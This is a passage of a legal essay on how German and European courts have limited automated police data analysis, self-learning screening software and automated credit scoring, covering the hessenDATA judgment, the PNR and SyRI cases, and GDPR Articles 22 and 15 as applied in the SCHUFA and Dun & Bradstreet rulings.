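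At the hearing in December 2022, the Hessian interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA and that the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. About 2,000 of these cases concerned a danger. The other 12,000 or so were precautionary, and the Court reviewed only the precautionary power.

Hesse justified the platform by pointing to its scattered police databases. They had developed side by side, each with its own users, types of data and permitted purposes, so officers could miss signs of a coming crime that were already in police files. Hesse cited the murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, as a particularly clear example of poor information flow. The state government added that terrorism and organised crime now generate large amounts of data in many formats, and that officers struggle to find what they need with conventional searches, especially under time pressure.

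The Court accepted that this aim was legitimate, that the software was suitable for it, and that no milder means would work equally well. Suitability is easy to satisfy, as Alexy observed, so the Court could find it without determining how many crimes hessenDATA had prevented. The Court decided the case on the last step of the proportionality test.

### Why analysis is an interference of its own

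The police had already collected the data, mostly in ordinary investigations and case work. Purpose limitation governs how they may use it afterwards. They may use data from intrusive surveillance for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow them to collect it again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. Even stricter rules apply to data from bugged homes and secretly searched computers, and each new use of that data requires a danger in the individual case.

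The Federal Constitutional Court considered these rules insufficient for automated analysis. They date from a time when people did most of the linking and reviewing, so the police could discover only as much as their working hours allowed. Analysis software is meant to remove that limit. The Court regarded this as a legitimate way to make policing more effective, but people lose the protection that slow work gave them. By linking records, software can reconstruct someone's movements, habits and relationships in a way no officer could by hand, as in the simple example of the car outside the dialysis clinic.

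Analysis therefore interferes with the informational self-determination of everyone whose data the software processes, and needs a justification beyond the one for collecting the data. How strong this justification must be depends on what the analysis can reveal and what may happen to people as a result.

### The features that count

The Court set out at length how a legislature can raise or lower the severity of an interference. The table summarises the main features.

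| Feature | Lowers severity | Raises severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the data | The state's own police | Other authorities, foreign states, intelligence services, social networks |
| Type of data | No biometric data, nothing from highly intrusive surveillance | Biometric data, intercepted calls, data from bugged homes or searched computers |
| People in the data | Suspects and their close contacts | Victims, witnesses and others who gave no cause for suspicion |
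| Retention | Strict limits on quantity and storage time | Large stores of traffic data without such limits |
| Adding files | An officer adds them manually for each analysis | Databases feed in automatically, or the platform is connected to the internet |
| Matching steps | A limited number of pre-programmed steps before a human must intervene | Long chains of automatic matching |
| Starting point | A search term tied to known facts | An open-ended search for statistical anomalies |
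| Results | Dangerous places, or simple matches | New information about particular people |
| Ratings of people | None | Machine ratings of how dangerous someone is |
| Errors | Safeguards for finding and correcting them | A high error rate, or results that are hard to check |
| Access rights | A few qualified officers, for precisely defined purposes | Many users, for loosely defined purposes |
| Use of the results | Specific conditions | No restrictions |

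Some of these features concern privacy and others concern what the police may do next. A witness to a traffic accident may not mind that the police have a record of it, but has more reason to worry if software links that record to a criminal investigation and officers start making inquiries. The Court treats the risk of such follow-up measures against uninvolved people as a major reason to consider an interference more severe. It also considers the risk of discrimination, which grows if the data is distorted or the software relies on mere correlations.

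The number of matching steps affects the same risk. Suppose a search starts with a suspect's phone number, then adds everyone who called it, and then everyone who shares an address with a caller. Each step brings in people with a weaker connection to the suspect. If the software has to stop after the first step, an officer must decide whether there is a reason to continue.

Legislatures face a more difficult choice about the starting point. Before anyone has identified a danger, the police do not know exactly what to look for, and the Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged that open-ended searches are then more likely to find something. Such searches are also more intrusive, because the software itself creates the connection between a person and a possible crime. Under the judgment, the police may search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns only if they have specific grounds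 in the individual case or rules limit the permissible methods.

As in the number plate case, the state's position is stronger if a comparison is quick and has no consequences for people who do not match, but this does little to protect someone the software wrongly links to a crime.

The Court did not assign weights to the features. A developer can tell that removing witness data makes a platform less intrusive, but cannot calculate whether this offsets an additional matching step. Developers can use the list to rank two versions of a platform reliably only if one is at least as restrained as the other in every respect.

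### Three levels of justification

Justification requires an identifiable danger (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb, liberty, the security of the state, or infrastructure vital to society. Specific facts must show what kind of incident might occur and that it will occur within a foreseeable time. They must also point to particular people whom the police know enough about to direct the measure mostly at them. General experience, such as that burglars often strike again, is not enough.

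A serious interference must meet both conditions, as must other covert surveillance that reaches deep into private life. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, mentions that the police could create comprehensive profiles of people and groups with one click.

A less serious interference requires only one of the conditions. If there is an identifiable danger, the police may also use the software to prevent considerable offences that do not threaten a particularly weighty interest. If a particularly weighty interest is at stake, they may use it before the danger is identifiable.

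For the least intrusive tools, compliance with purpose limitation may be enough. A tool can qualify if it reveals no more about people's lives than the police could realistically have found out, more slowly, by hand, or if it is designed solely to identify dangerous places and generates no personal information. Even so, the police may not analyse personal data without any grounds.

A legislature that wants to allow precautionary analysis must therefore restrict the tool and put the basic restrictions in the statute. Parliament has to determine which datasets the police may integrate, limit the degree of automation, rule out self-learning systems, and exclude data from bugged homes and remote computer searches. Ministries or the police may settle technical details, but they have to document and publish their rules.

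### One tool in three configurations

Suppose a gang is blowing up cash machines across a German state, often underneath occupied flats. The police have one analysis tool that could be configured in three ways, each with its own statute.

In the first configuration, the tool receives the dates and locations of earlier explosions, without names, and calculates which bank branches the police should watch. Because its results concern only places, it falls on the lowest level, where compliance with purpose limitation may be sufficient.

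In the second, an officer enters the name of a man convicted over an earlier explosion. The tool searches the state police's own records on suspects and their close contacts, follows at most two links from his name, and lists the matches. It finds connections that a detective might never have found by hand, but it includes few uninvolved people and does not rate anybody. It probably belongs on the middle level. Since the explosions endanger lives, the police could use the tool before a particular attack was identifiable. If the gang were stealing cars, the police would have to wait for an identifiable danger.

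The third configuration uses all case files and two years of radio cell data. It searches for unusual movements and scores each person's probable involvement. This is a serious interference. The threat to life satisfies one of the two conditions, but the police also need facts that point to a coming attack and to particular people. If they have no idea who belongs to the gang, they may not run the search, even though they would most want to run it then.

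The placement of the second configuration is open to dispute because the Court did not say how many links are too many. The example also assumes that each statute permits only the configuration described. If the law allowed the third configuration and the police chose the second in the software's settings, a court would treat the law as a serious interference.

### Why both laws failed

The statutes in Hesse and Hamburg allowed almost everything in the right-hand column of the table. They did not specify which datasets the police could use or distinguish suspects from uninvolved people. ComVor contained data on people who had reported a crime, witnessed one or been in a road accident. When the judges asked about these people, the Hessian ministry replied that nobody in the data was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because being documented in the system made a person involved. Under that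 definition, limiting the analysis to involved people would have excluded nobody.

Radio cell queries added to the problem. The federal data protection commissioner told the Court that a single query yields around 100,000 items of data, and Hesse's commissioner said that two years' worth was accessible in that state. The ministry answered that the police used traffic data only to avert dangers and never for precautionary analysis, but the statute did not clearly require this. The police also did not label the records in the case management system by origin, so it was unclear how they could reliably filter out data from intrusive surveillance.

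The permitted methods were just as broad. Neither statute ruled out data mining, open-ended searches or ratings of individuals. Hamburg had tried to exclude advanced methods by writing "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis". The Federal Constitutional Court saw no significant difference between the terms, especially as the statute still named objectives that required data mining.

The governments defended the laws by arguing that police practice was much more restrained than the laws allowed and that the technology for unlimited analysis did not exist. The Court held that it must judge a power by the interferences it legally permits, even if the authorities do not intend to use it fully. A vendor therefore cannot make an overly broad law constitutional by switching off a function. If current practice were decisive, the police could expand their surveillance with a software update,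 without a vote in parliament. Most people also never learn that the police have analysed their data, so they cannot ask a court to correct the practice case by case.

Both states also relied on the rule that police could use the software only in "justified individual cases". Hesse explained that its officers had to suspect that someone had committed a listed offence and predict that similar offences would follow. The Court saw some value in this approach, which excludes purely speculative searches, and said that a law permitting a more limited tool could build on it. However, the police had also identified whole fields of crime in which they always expected repeat offences. They routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable, without checking whether a particular record could help with the case.

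The two governments pointed out that the Court had accepted an individual-case requirement in other security laws. The judges agreed, but those laws either authorised less serious interferences or already contained a separate threshold. They contrasted the police laws with § 6a(3) of the Counter-Terrorism Database Act, which they had upheld. That provision allows federal authorities to make extended use of a database for specific projects against serious international terrorism. Facts must justify the assumption that such an offence will occur, and the use must be necessary to clarify further circumstances of the individual case. The Court reads this as requiring an identifiable danger. The act also restricts the database to counter-terrorism data and specifies the types of data and the people it may cover. The database therefore resembles the left-hand column of the table, but its extended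 use is still subject to the stricter threshold.

The list of offences in the two police laws was also a problem because it included acts of preparation, which a person can commit before anyone else is in danger. Under the Court's ruling, legislatures may refer to these offences only if they also require a danger to the life or other interest that the offence is meant to protect.

### What the Court struck down and what it left open

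The Court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void. It also found Hesse's power unconstitutional, but let it stand until 30 September 2023 at the latest because the police there used it regularly and had not exploited its most far-reaching possibilities. In the meantime, the police could use it only if specific facts suggested that someone had committed a particularly serious offence and they expected similar offences that would endanger people's lives or the state. They had to explain each use in writing, including why the data was suitable. They could not use data from phone surveillance, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive sources.

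The power to analyse data to avert a danger remained in force in both states. The complainants had not shown in sufficient detail how other parts of the laws might violate their rights, so the Federal Constitutional Court did not examine those parts. It did not decide whether the interests that the laws protected were weighty enough, whether the rules on oversight and transparency were adequate, or whether the police complied with purpose limitation. It also left open whether a statute must restrict data and methods even when it already requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. If it need not, a legislature could authorise a very powerful tool as long as it set the threshold for using it high enough.

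### The laws that followed

The judgment encouraged legislation. Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026) describes a wave of new federal and state laws and bills. Bäuerle notes that the Court had already reviewed the information powers of security agencies in nearly three dozen decisions, and that here too it demanded improvements without rejecting the instrument altogether. Legislatures could therefore read the judgment as instructions for drafting a valid law.

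Hesse revised § 25a in 2023 and continued to use hessenDATA. North Rhine-Westphalia, which runs Gotham under the name DAR, amended its law extensively in late 2025 and may still use the software. Bavaria has a Gotham-based platform called VeRA and a provision for it in Article 61a of its police act. According to *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the Bavarian police had used VeRA for at least a year without any legal basis. GFF, a Berlin organisation that brings test cases on basic rights, backed the complaints that led to the 2023 judgment. By December 2026, police in four states were analysing data with Palantir's help, according to *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (Kurz, 2026).

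Other governments have drafted their own laws. GFF commented on drafts from Saxony-Anhalt in May 2025 and Baden-Württemberg in August 2025. In Lower Saxony, the government proposed a new § 45a for the state's police act. Pfeffer (2026), who teaches at Hamburg's police academy, assessed the bill for the state parliament that February in *Stellungnahme Zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Niedersächsischen Polizei- und Ordnungsbehördengesetzes*. Pfeffer called the power extremely intrusive and found that some points violated the constitution and needed amendment before the bill passed. According to the assessment, the government wants to prevent danger more effectively, respond to the growing role of data in police work, and comply with recent Constitutional Court rulings. The last aim shows how much the argument has moved from whether to permit such software to how a statute should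 limit it.

In spring 2026, the federal interior ministry circulated drafts that would let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police analyse data across separate proceedings. GFF's *Stellungnahme der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte e.V* (2026) objected that the drafts would permit software such as Gotham without requiring protection against errors, leaks or manipulation. It also objected that nobody had produced evidence that the new powers would make police work more effective. The lack of evidence is a serious criticism of the policy, but it may carry less weight in court, because in 2023 the judges accepted the suitability of hessenDATA without demanding figures on its success.

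At the end of August the federal plans were still bills. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that they do nothing to stop officers from searching far more data than they need to, and that they leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people effective access to the courts. The 2023 judgment had stated only general requirements on these questions.

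The new laws must also comply with European rules. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that police analysis tools usually count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The opinion for Lower Saxony explains that the classification depends on how the police use a tool, for example whether they use it to assess someone's risk of committing an offence. Because the act leaves member states considerable latitude here, Pfeffer concludes that the Basic Law, rather than the Charter, remains the standard for reviewing the powers. The act does not cover national security, so Pfeffer reads it as excluding the bill's provisions on terrorism and threats to the state. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

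### The complaints now before the Court

People can normally go to the Federal Constitutional Court only after losing in the ordinary courts. Covert analysis is an exception, because the people affected may never find out about it. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at GFF, explains in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* that complainants can directly challenge a law allowing such analysis if they show that the law is relatively likely to affect them.

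GFF challenged the revised Hessian law in this way in June 2024 and the Bavarian law in July 2025. In February 2026, the Court declined to hear GFF's 2022 complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia, which had changed its law in the meantime. Görlitz attributes the refusal to those changes, so little can be inferred from it about whether the new version is constitutional. The Hessian case was still pending on 1 December 2026, and GFF lists the Bavarian case as pending too.

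In the Hessian case, GFF argues that parliament left essential rules to the police instead of setting clear limits itself. The 2023 judgment allows some delegation, so the dispute is about which rules must be in the statute. If the Court accepts a general framework with published police rules, states can adapt their systems without a new vote each time. A stricter ruling would require parliaments to decide more of the technical design themselves.

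The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, supports the Bavarian complaint. Constanze Kurz spoke for it at the 2022 hearing and later gave a joint talk with Görlitz, "Blackbox Palantir". GFF's technical objection is that outsiders cannot tell how the software establishes its connections, and that it reproduces errors and discrimination already present in police data. This objection applies whether or not the software learns. In 2023 the judges noted that even a rigidly programmed system can be too complex for its users or the people affected to check its results. Under their criteria, this opacity makes the interference more severe but does not by itself make the software unlawful. The states can respond by simplifying the analysis, adding checks or raising the threshold.

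In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, the legal scholars Bergemann and Kinz (2026) also criticise the new laws, finding it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the options the Court described, above all the choice of which datasets to include. One possible explanation is that the data that would be excluded is what the police find most useful. Hesse called its case management data extremely important, partly because it contained entries too recent to appear in any other police system.

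Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to the step before analysis, in which the police combine data on suspects, victims, witnesses and uninvolved people in a permanent pool. Botta regards this as a serious interference even if nobody ever runs a search, and considers the laws unconstitutional because they set neither time limits for storage nor conditions for including data. The 2023 judgment offers some support, since it treats joining previously separate data as an interference in its own right. However, the Court based its three levels on what an analysis can reveal and did not say how severe the mere existence of a pool is. If the Court adopted Botta's view, restricting searches would no longer be enough, and the police would have to justify which records they copy into the platform and how long they keep them there.

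## Why courts limit self-learning systems

The German judges also considered how software reaches its results, as did other European courts. These courts agree that a measure restricting a right must rest on criteria that someone can know beforehand and review afterwards. Criteria set beforehand stop an authority from inventing its grounds after picking a person, and let reviewers check whether it followed them. A self-learning system can undermine both safeguards because it changes its own criteria. The leading judgment concerns air passengers.

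### The cases on Canada and on phone data

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, containing details such as the itinerary, contact information, baggage and method of payment. The EU negotiated an agreement to send these records to Canada, whose authorities would analyse them automatically before each plane landed. In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the analysis could cover every passenger, because exempting some groups would give offenders a way to avoid it. The court also found the scheme suitable for protecting public security, having seen figures of 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year.

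The judges were more concerned about mistakes. The analysis applied general models to unverified data, so it was bound to flag some people wrongly. The Court therefore required non-discriminatory models that were specific and reliable enough to single out people under reasonable suspicion. An official also had to re-examine every match before Canada took any measure against the passenger. The agreement could not go ahead as drafted, partly because it allowed the transfer of sensitive data, such as data on religion or health.

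In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied these requirements to French rules on the automated analysis of traffic and location data from all users of phone and internet services. A state may analyse data this way only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The analysis must be strictly limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review it and issue a binding decision. The state must also re-examine its models regularly to keep them reliable and up to date. In both cases the Court assumed that somebody had fixed the models in advance, and it did not discuss software that revises its own models.

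### Passenger data inside the EU

That question arose under the EU's own PNR Directive of 2016. Airlines must send passenger records for all flights between the EU and other countries to a Passenger Information Unit in the member state concerned. The unit's software compares each record with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", and an official reviews every match before passing it on. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, *Ligue des droits humains*, in June 2022.

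The criteria are meant to find offenders whom the police do not yet know. According to the European Commission's (2020) review of the directive, passengers may stand out because they booked through an agency that traffickers use, chose a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would take, or packed luggage that does not fit the length of their stay. The units derive such criteria from past cases. For example, one booking matched criteria created after the arrest of other smugglers, and the police arrested the passenger, previously unknown to them, with four kilograms of heroin.

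The Court of Justice considered the interference serious because the directive subjects everyone who takes such a flight to screening without any suspicion. It upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. For instance, the text allowed comparison with "relevant databases", which the Court limited to databases on people or objects that the authorities are looking for.

The court read "pre-determined criteria" as excluding machine learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", in particular the criteria and their weights. For example, a unit screening passengers might give a booking two points for a cash payment and one point for being made at the last minute. If the software learns from last month's results and raises the second figure to four overnight, the unit will assess the next morning's passengers using a weight that no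 official has approved.

The EU legislature could avoid this argument by deleting one word from the directive. But the Court also gave a reason that would survive that amendment, because it rests on Article 47 of the Charter, which a directive cannot change. The Court reasoned that because artificial intelligence is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Individual review of matches would then be pointless, and passengers might lose their Article 47 right to an effective judicial remedy, especially if they wanted to show that a result was discriminatory. However, the Court worded this reason cautiously, and it supported the claim of opacity only by citing its Advocate General, who advises the judges on how to decide a case.

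Criteria set in advance need not be public. The authorities may withhold them from passengers during the administrative procedure, but passengers must still learn enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. Once a case reaches court, both the judge and the passenger must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works, though the passenger's access may be limited where state security is under threat. The unit's data protection officer also needs access to the criteria. The criteria must target conduct rather than traits such as ethnic origin or religion, and must take account of both exonerating and incriminating circumstances.

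### False matches and necessity

The Court relied on figures from the European Commission's review, which found that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 proved to be wrong matches when an official checked them. The Commission reports that the software flagged 0.25% of passengers in 2018 and 0.59% in 2019, and that the units passed on 0.04% and 0.11%. Officials therefore discarded about 84% of matches in 2018 and 81% in 2019, the latter slightly fewer than five out of six. Some of these passengers had the same name as someone on a list. Even a confirmed match does not prove guilt, since it means only that an official thought the case worth passing on.

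Early figures from Austria look much worse. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, cites an official document according to which the Austrian unit received 7,633,867 records between February and 14 May 2019. The software produced about 490 hits a day, but officials confirmed only 51 matches in the whole period, or roughly one hit in a thousand. Airport staff intervened in 30 cases. Countries may count hits differently, so these figures do not establish that Austria's software was much less accurate than other countries' software.

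The directive requires fixed criteria, so these errors are not evidence against self-learning software in particular. Any system that looks for a few people in a very large crowd tends to produce them. Take some invented numbers: 1,000,000 people travel, and 100 of them are real targets. The software detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 90 targets and misses 10, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent travellers. The share of matches that are correct is

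90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces eleven false matches for every target found, because innocent travellers outnumber targets by about ten thousand to one. The rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the matches to be correct.

Such a system can still be legally suitable. An authority that checked 1,090 travellers at random would find, on average, about a tenth of one target. The Court of Justice likewise held that false matches limit the suitability of passenger screening but do not make it unsuitable, since the software had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. However, the Court held that suitability depends essentially on the human check. In the example, officials have to clear about 1,000 innocent people, and if they approve every match, all of them may face further measures.

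Necessity is harder to establish, because the state has to ask whether it could find the same targets while flagging fewer innocent people. If another set of criteria also finds 90 targets but wrongly flags only 400 travellers, without intruding further on anyone's privacy, the state can hardly justify keeping the original set. The Court therefore expects the units to use their experience to reduce false matches, though it did not specify how many are acceptable.

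This part of the judgment can be used to argue against the limit on self-learning. A system that constantly adjusted its criteria might itself reduce the false matches from 1,000 to 400. The European Commission regards a false match as a greater interference with a passenger's rights than the storage of their data, so sparing 600 people would be a gain for liberty. The Court did not weigh this possible gain against the loss of review when it excluded self-learning systems. A state could perhaps obtain much of the gain by having software propose new criteria and officials approve them before use. The judgment seems to permit this, since the Court objected to changes made without human intervention or review.

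### France, the Netherlands and Germany

The French constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), had dealt with self-learning software four years earlier in *Decision 2018-765 DC*. Parliament had passed a bill allowing the administration to make more kinds of individual decisions solely by algorithm. The bill's opponents argued that if an algorithm revised its own rules, the administration would not know which rules it had applied, and would have handed its rule-making power to software.

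The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the provision because it read the bill as letting algorithms apply only criteria that the responsible authority had defined in advance. The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain in detail to the person concerned how the algorithm treated their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules therefore may not be the sole basis of a decision unless the authority controls and validates the revisions. An algorithm also may not be the sole basis if the authority cannot disclose how it works without breaching a legally protected secret. If a person appeals to the administration, it must reconsider the case without relying exclusively on the algorithm.

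The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, known as SyRI, linked data from several authorities to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it was too opaque and too difficult to verify. The government had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but the court could not verify this, and the legislation left room for more advanced techniques. People were not automatically told that they had been flagged. The court's finding did not depend on whether SyRI was self-learning.

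In its 2023 judgment on police data, the Federal Constitutional Court cited *Ligue des droits humains* on the difficulty of scrutinising machine learning. It observed that such systems are useful because they refine the profiles police officers use and may create entirely new ones. In doing so, they can move further away from what humans originally programmed, until the state can no longer supervise them. If the software comes from a private company or a foreign state, outsiders might also manipulate or read the data unnoticed. The police may therefore use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards to compensate for the reduced scrutiny. The court left the details open but suggested that complex matching software might require a statutory duty to monitor its performance over time.

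None of the four courts banned machine learning from public administration altogether. The Court of Justice came closest to forbidding a technique. It barred passenger screening with systems that can change their criteria without human intervention or review. The French decision requires validation only where the algorithm decides alone, so an official may still consult a self-revising system. The Dutch court required the legislation to make the system verifiable. The German court also set conditions, but a legislature must exclude self-learning systems if it wants the police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger.

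### Testing the argument

The reasoning in *Ligue des droits humains* can be set out in three premises:

1. If software changes its own criteria without human review, nobody can state which criteria it applied to a particular person.
2. If nobody can state the criteria, nobody can check whether there were good grounds for flagging that person.
3. If nobody can check the grounds, the person has no effective remedy.

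A decision by self-learning software can sometimes be reviewed even after the software has changed its criteria. An authority can save every version of the software and record which version screened which passenger, so that an expert can rerun the case years later. The passenger still faces criteria that no official approved, and a saved copy of millions of numbers does not explain a match. The remaining difficulty is that nobody understands the criteria, and stopping the software from changing them would not fix that.

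The second premise is also too strong. An official can assess whether the facts in a booking justify suspicion without knowing why the software selected it. Discrimination is harder to detect this way because it shows up in patterns across many matches. Auditors can compare how often the software flags different groups, but an individual passenger who goes to court seldom has the data to do so.

How far the third premise holds depends on what happens after a match. When an authority refuses somebody a benefit, it must issue a decision, and a court can annul it if the authority cannot justify the decision independently of the software. But when officers search a traveller's suitcase, the traveller may never learn that software was involved. The argument is therefore strongest for covert screening.

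Suppose a developer trains a model on old passenger records, freezes it, and has an official approve it before use. The model cannot modify anything, so it falls outside the wording of the exclusion. A commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) likewise describes the judgment as a restriction on systems with a particular capability, whereas others have called it a de facto ban on machine learning. Whether the exclusion covers a frozen model should depend on whether people can understand the model. A frozen scorecard with twelve weights is a list of pre-determined criteria, even if a computer calculated the weights, but a frozen network with millions of weights is as opaque as one that continues to learn, and the Court's concern about remedies applies fully to it.

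Fixed criteria do not guarantee review. If a ministry applied ten simple, unchanging rules but kept them secret, nobody outside the ministry could check them. SyRI's legislation failed for much the same reason. In France, such rules could not be the sole basis of a decision, and under the passenger data judgment the ministry would have to show them to the judge. Secrecy is easier to fix than the opacity of a large model, however, because the ministry only has to disclose the rules.

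Explanation tools make the legal result less clear. Some change one detail of a booking at a time and measure how the model's score changes. If a tool indicates that a cash payment and an unusual detour raised the score, the official and the passenger have something specific to argue about. But such a tool estimates how the model behaves, so its explanation can be plausible but inaccurate, and two tools may explain the same match differently. The Court of Justice said only that understanding a match might be impossible, so an authority may still prove that its explanations are reliable. Even with good explanations, a unit could not use software that rewrote its criteria without review, because the criteria would no longer be pre-determined.

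### The reply that humans are opaque too

Defenders of self-learning systems can reply that courts demand more of software than of people. A customs officer who picks a traveller out of a queue may be unable to say why, and the reasons the officer writes down afterwards may be rationalisations. The officer's judgement also changes with experience, and no superior approves each change. In some respects software is easier to examine, since an authority can test it on thousands of invented bookings that differ only in the passenger's nationality, but cannot have an officer judge the same queue afresh.

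This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that opacity alone should disqualify a system. But the officer must give grounds, and a judge can examine whether these are true and sufficient without knowing what went on in the officer's mind. A hunch does not amount to reasonable suspicion, however often the officer has been right before. Courts can treat a match the same way, as a lead for which a human must find independent grounds. Under the passenger data judgment, a unit may not pass on a match if its review finds nothing to support a reasonable suspicion.

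Screening software can also apply the same error to every passenger entering a country, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the travellers in one queue. This difference in scale justifies stricter rules for mass screening than for human judgement, but it is a much weaker reason to restrict a self-learning tool that helps a detective sort the files of a single case.

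## Automated decisions about individuals and the right to an explanation

Travellers may never learn that screening software flagged them, but customers know at once when a company turns them down, and they usually want a reason. Article 8 of the Charter contains no rule on individual decisions, so the EU legislature put two in the GDPR, which apply to both companies and authorities. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to information about the logic behind such decisions.

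### The elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a welfare benefit has a legal effect. Refusing an online credit application or rejecting a job applicant, the two examples in the recitals, may not change a person's legal position but can affect them just as significantly. A music service's choice of the next song presumably has neither kind of effect. Profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's reliability, health, finances or similar traits, falls under Article 22 only if it leads to a decision with such effects.

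The Court of Justice reads the rule as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects, although the wording suggests that people must object before it protects them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise calls it a general ban. A company therefore cannot comply just by adding an opt-out button. From the first decision onwards, it needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent.

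A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Further restrictions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

The safeguards listed in Article 22(3) of the GDPR do not include an explanation. Recital 71 mentions one, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and is not binding by itself. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean a general description of the system or the reasons for one person's result. Scholars disputed for years whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

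### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data. It told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden administrative court, which referred the case, had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

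The Court wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its calculation, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. It did not ban credit scoring, because a national law may authorise it. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law validly did so.

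A scoring firm can therefore no longer avoid Article 22 just by leaving the decision to another firm. Suppose a vendor sells the same score to two landlords. The first rejects everyone below 60 points. The second also looks at income and references, and often accepts people with low scores. The same calculation is a decision in the first case and probably not in the second. The vendor must find out how its customers use the score, or assume that Article 22 applies and prepare for it. The contract exception will seldom help, because the person being scored usually has no contract with the vendor. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so terms of use that tell landlords to consider other facts give the vendor little protection if landlords ignore those terms.

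### The ten-euro phone contract

As the law firm Arthur Cox notes, the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much a company must explain. The Court of Justice answered that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which arose from a dispute in Vienna. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low.

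CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to explain the logic behind her score. The agency challenged the order in court, pleading trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. The Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell how her score had been produced, because the agency had told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". She then tried to have the ruling enforced, but the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already done enough. When she challenged that decision, the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information she had received showed a very good credit standing, although the agency had apparently concluded that she could not afford ten euros a month.

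The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed at least four things:

- the personal data behind each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let her check these details, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

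The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation". It reasoned that the provision serves people's right to contest an automated decision, which they cannot use properly unless they understand the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and, as the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds, how it used them. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

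The Court suggested that a company could tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Lawyers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. A company can find one as the explanation tools for passenger screening do, by changing an entry and running the calculation again. The rerun has to use the version of the model that made the decision. The Geneva banking law centre CDBF considers counterfactual explanations a good method in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, and refers to a 2018 article on them by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

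The words "actually applied" were important for CK because the agency's account did not match its result. The Court said that the agency must explain the difference. She could also demand the assessment the agency sent to the phone operator if she had never received it. The Court had held in another case in November 2024 that the GDPR's information duties also cover data that a company generates itself.

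### Two letters about one score

Suppose a credit agency starts everyone at 60 points. It deducts 5 for each change of address in the past two years and 10 for each unpaid bill on record, and adds 8 for a bank account held for more than five years. An applicant has moved three times, has one unpaid bill of 80 euros and has had the same account for nine years. Her score is

60 − (3 × 5) − 10 + 8 = 43.

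The phone operator requires 50 points and refuses her.

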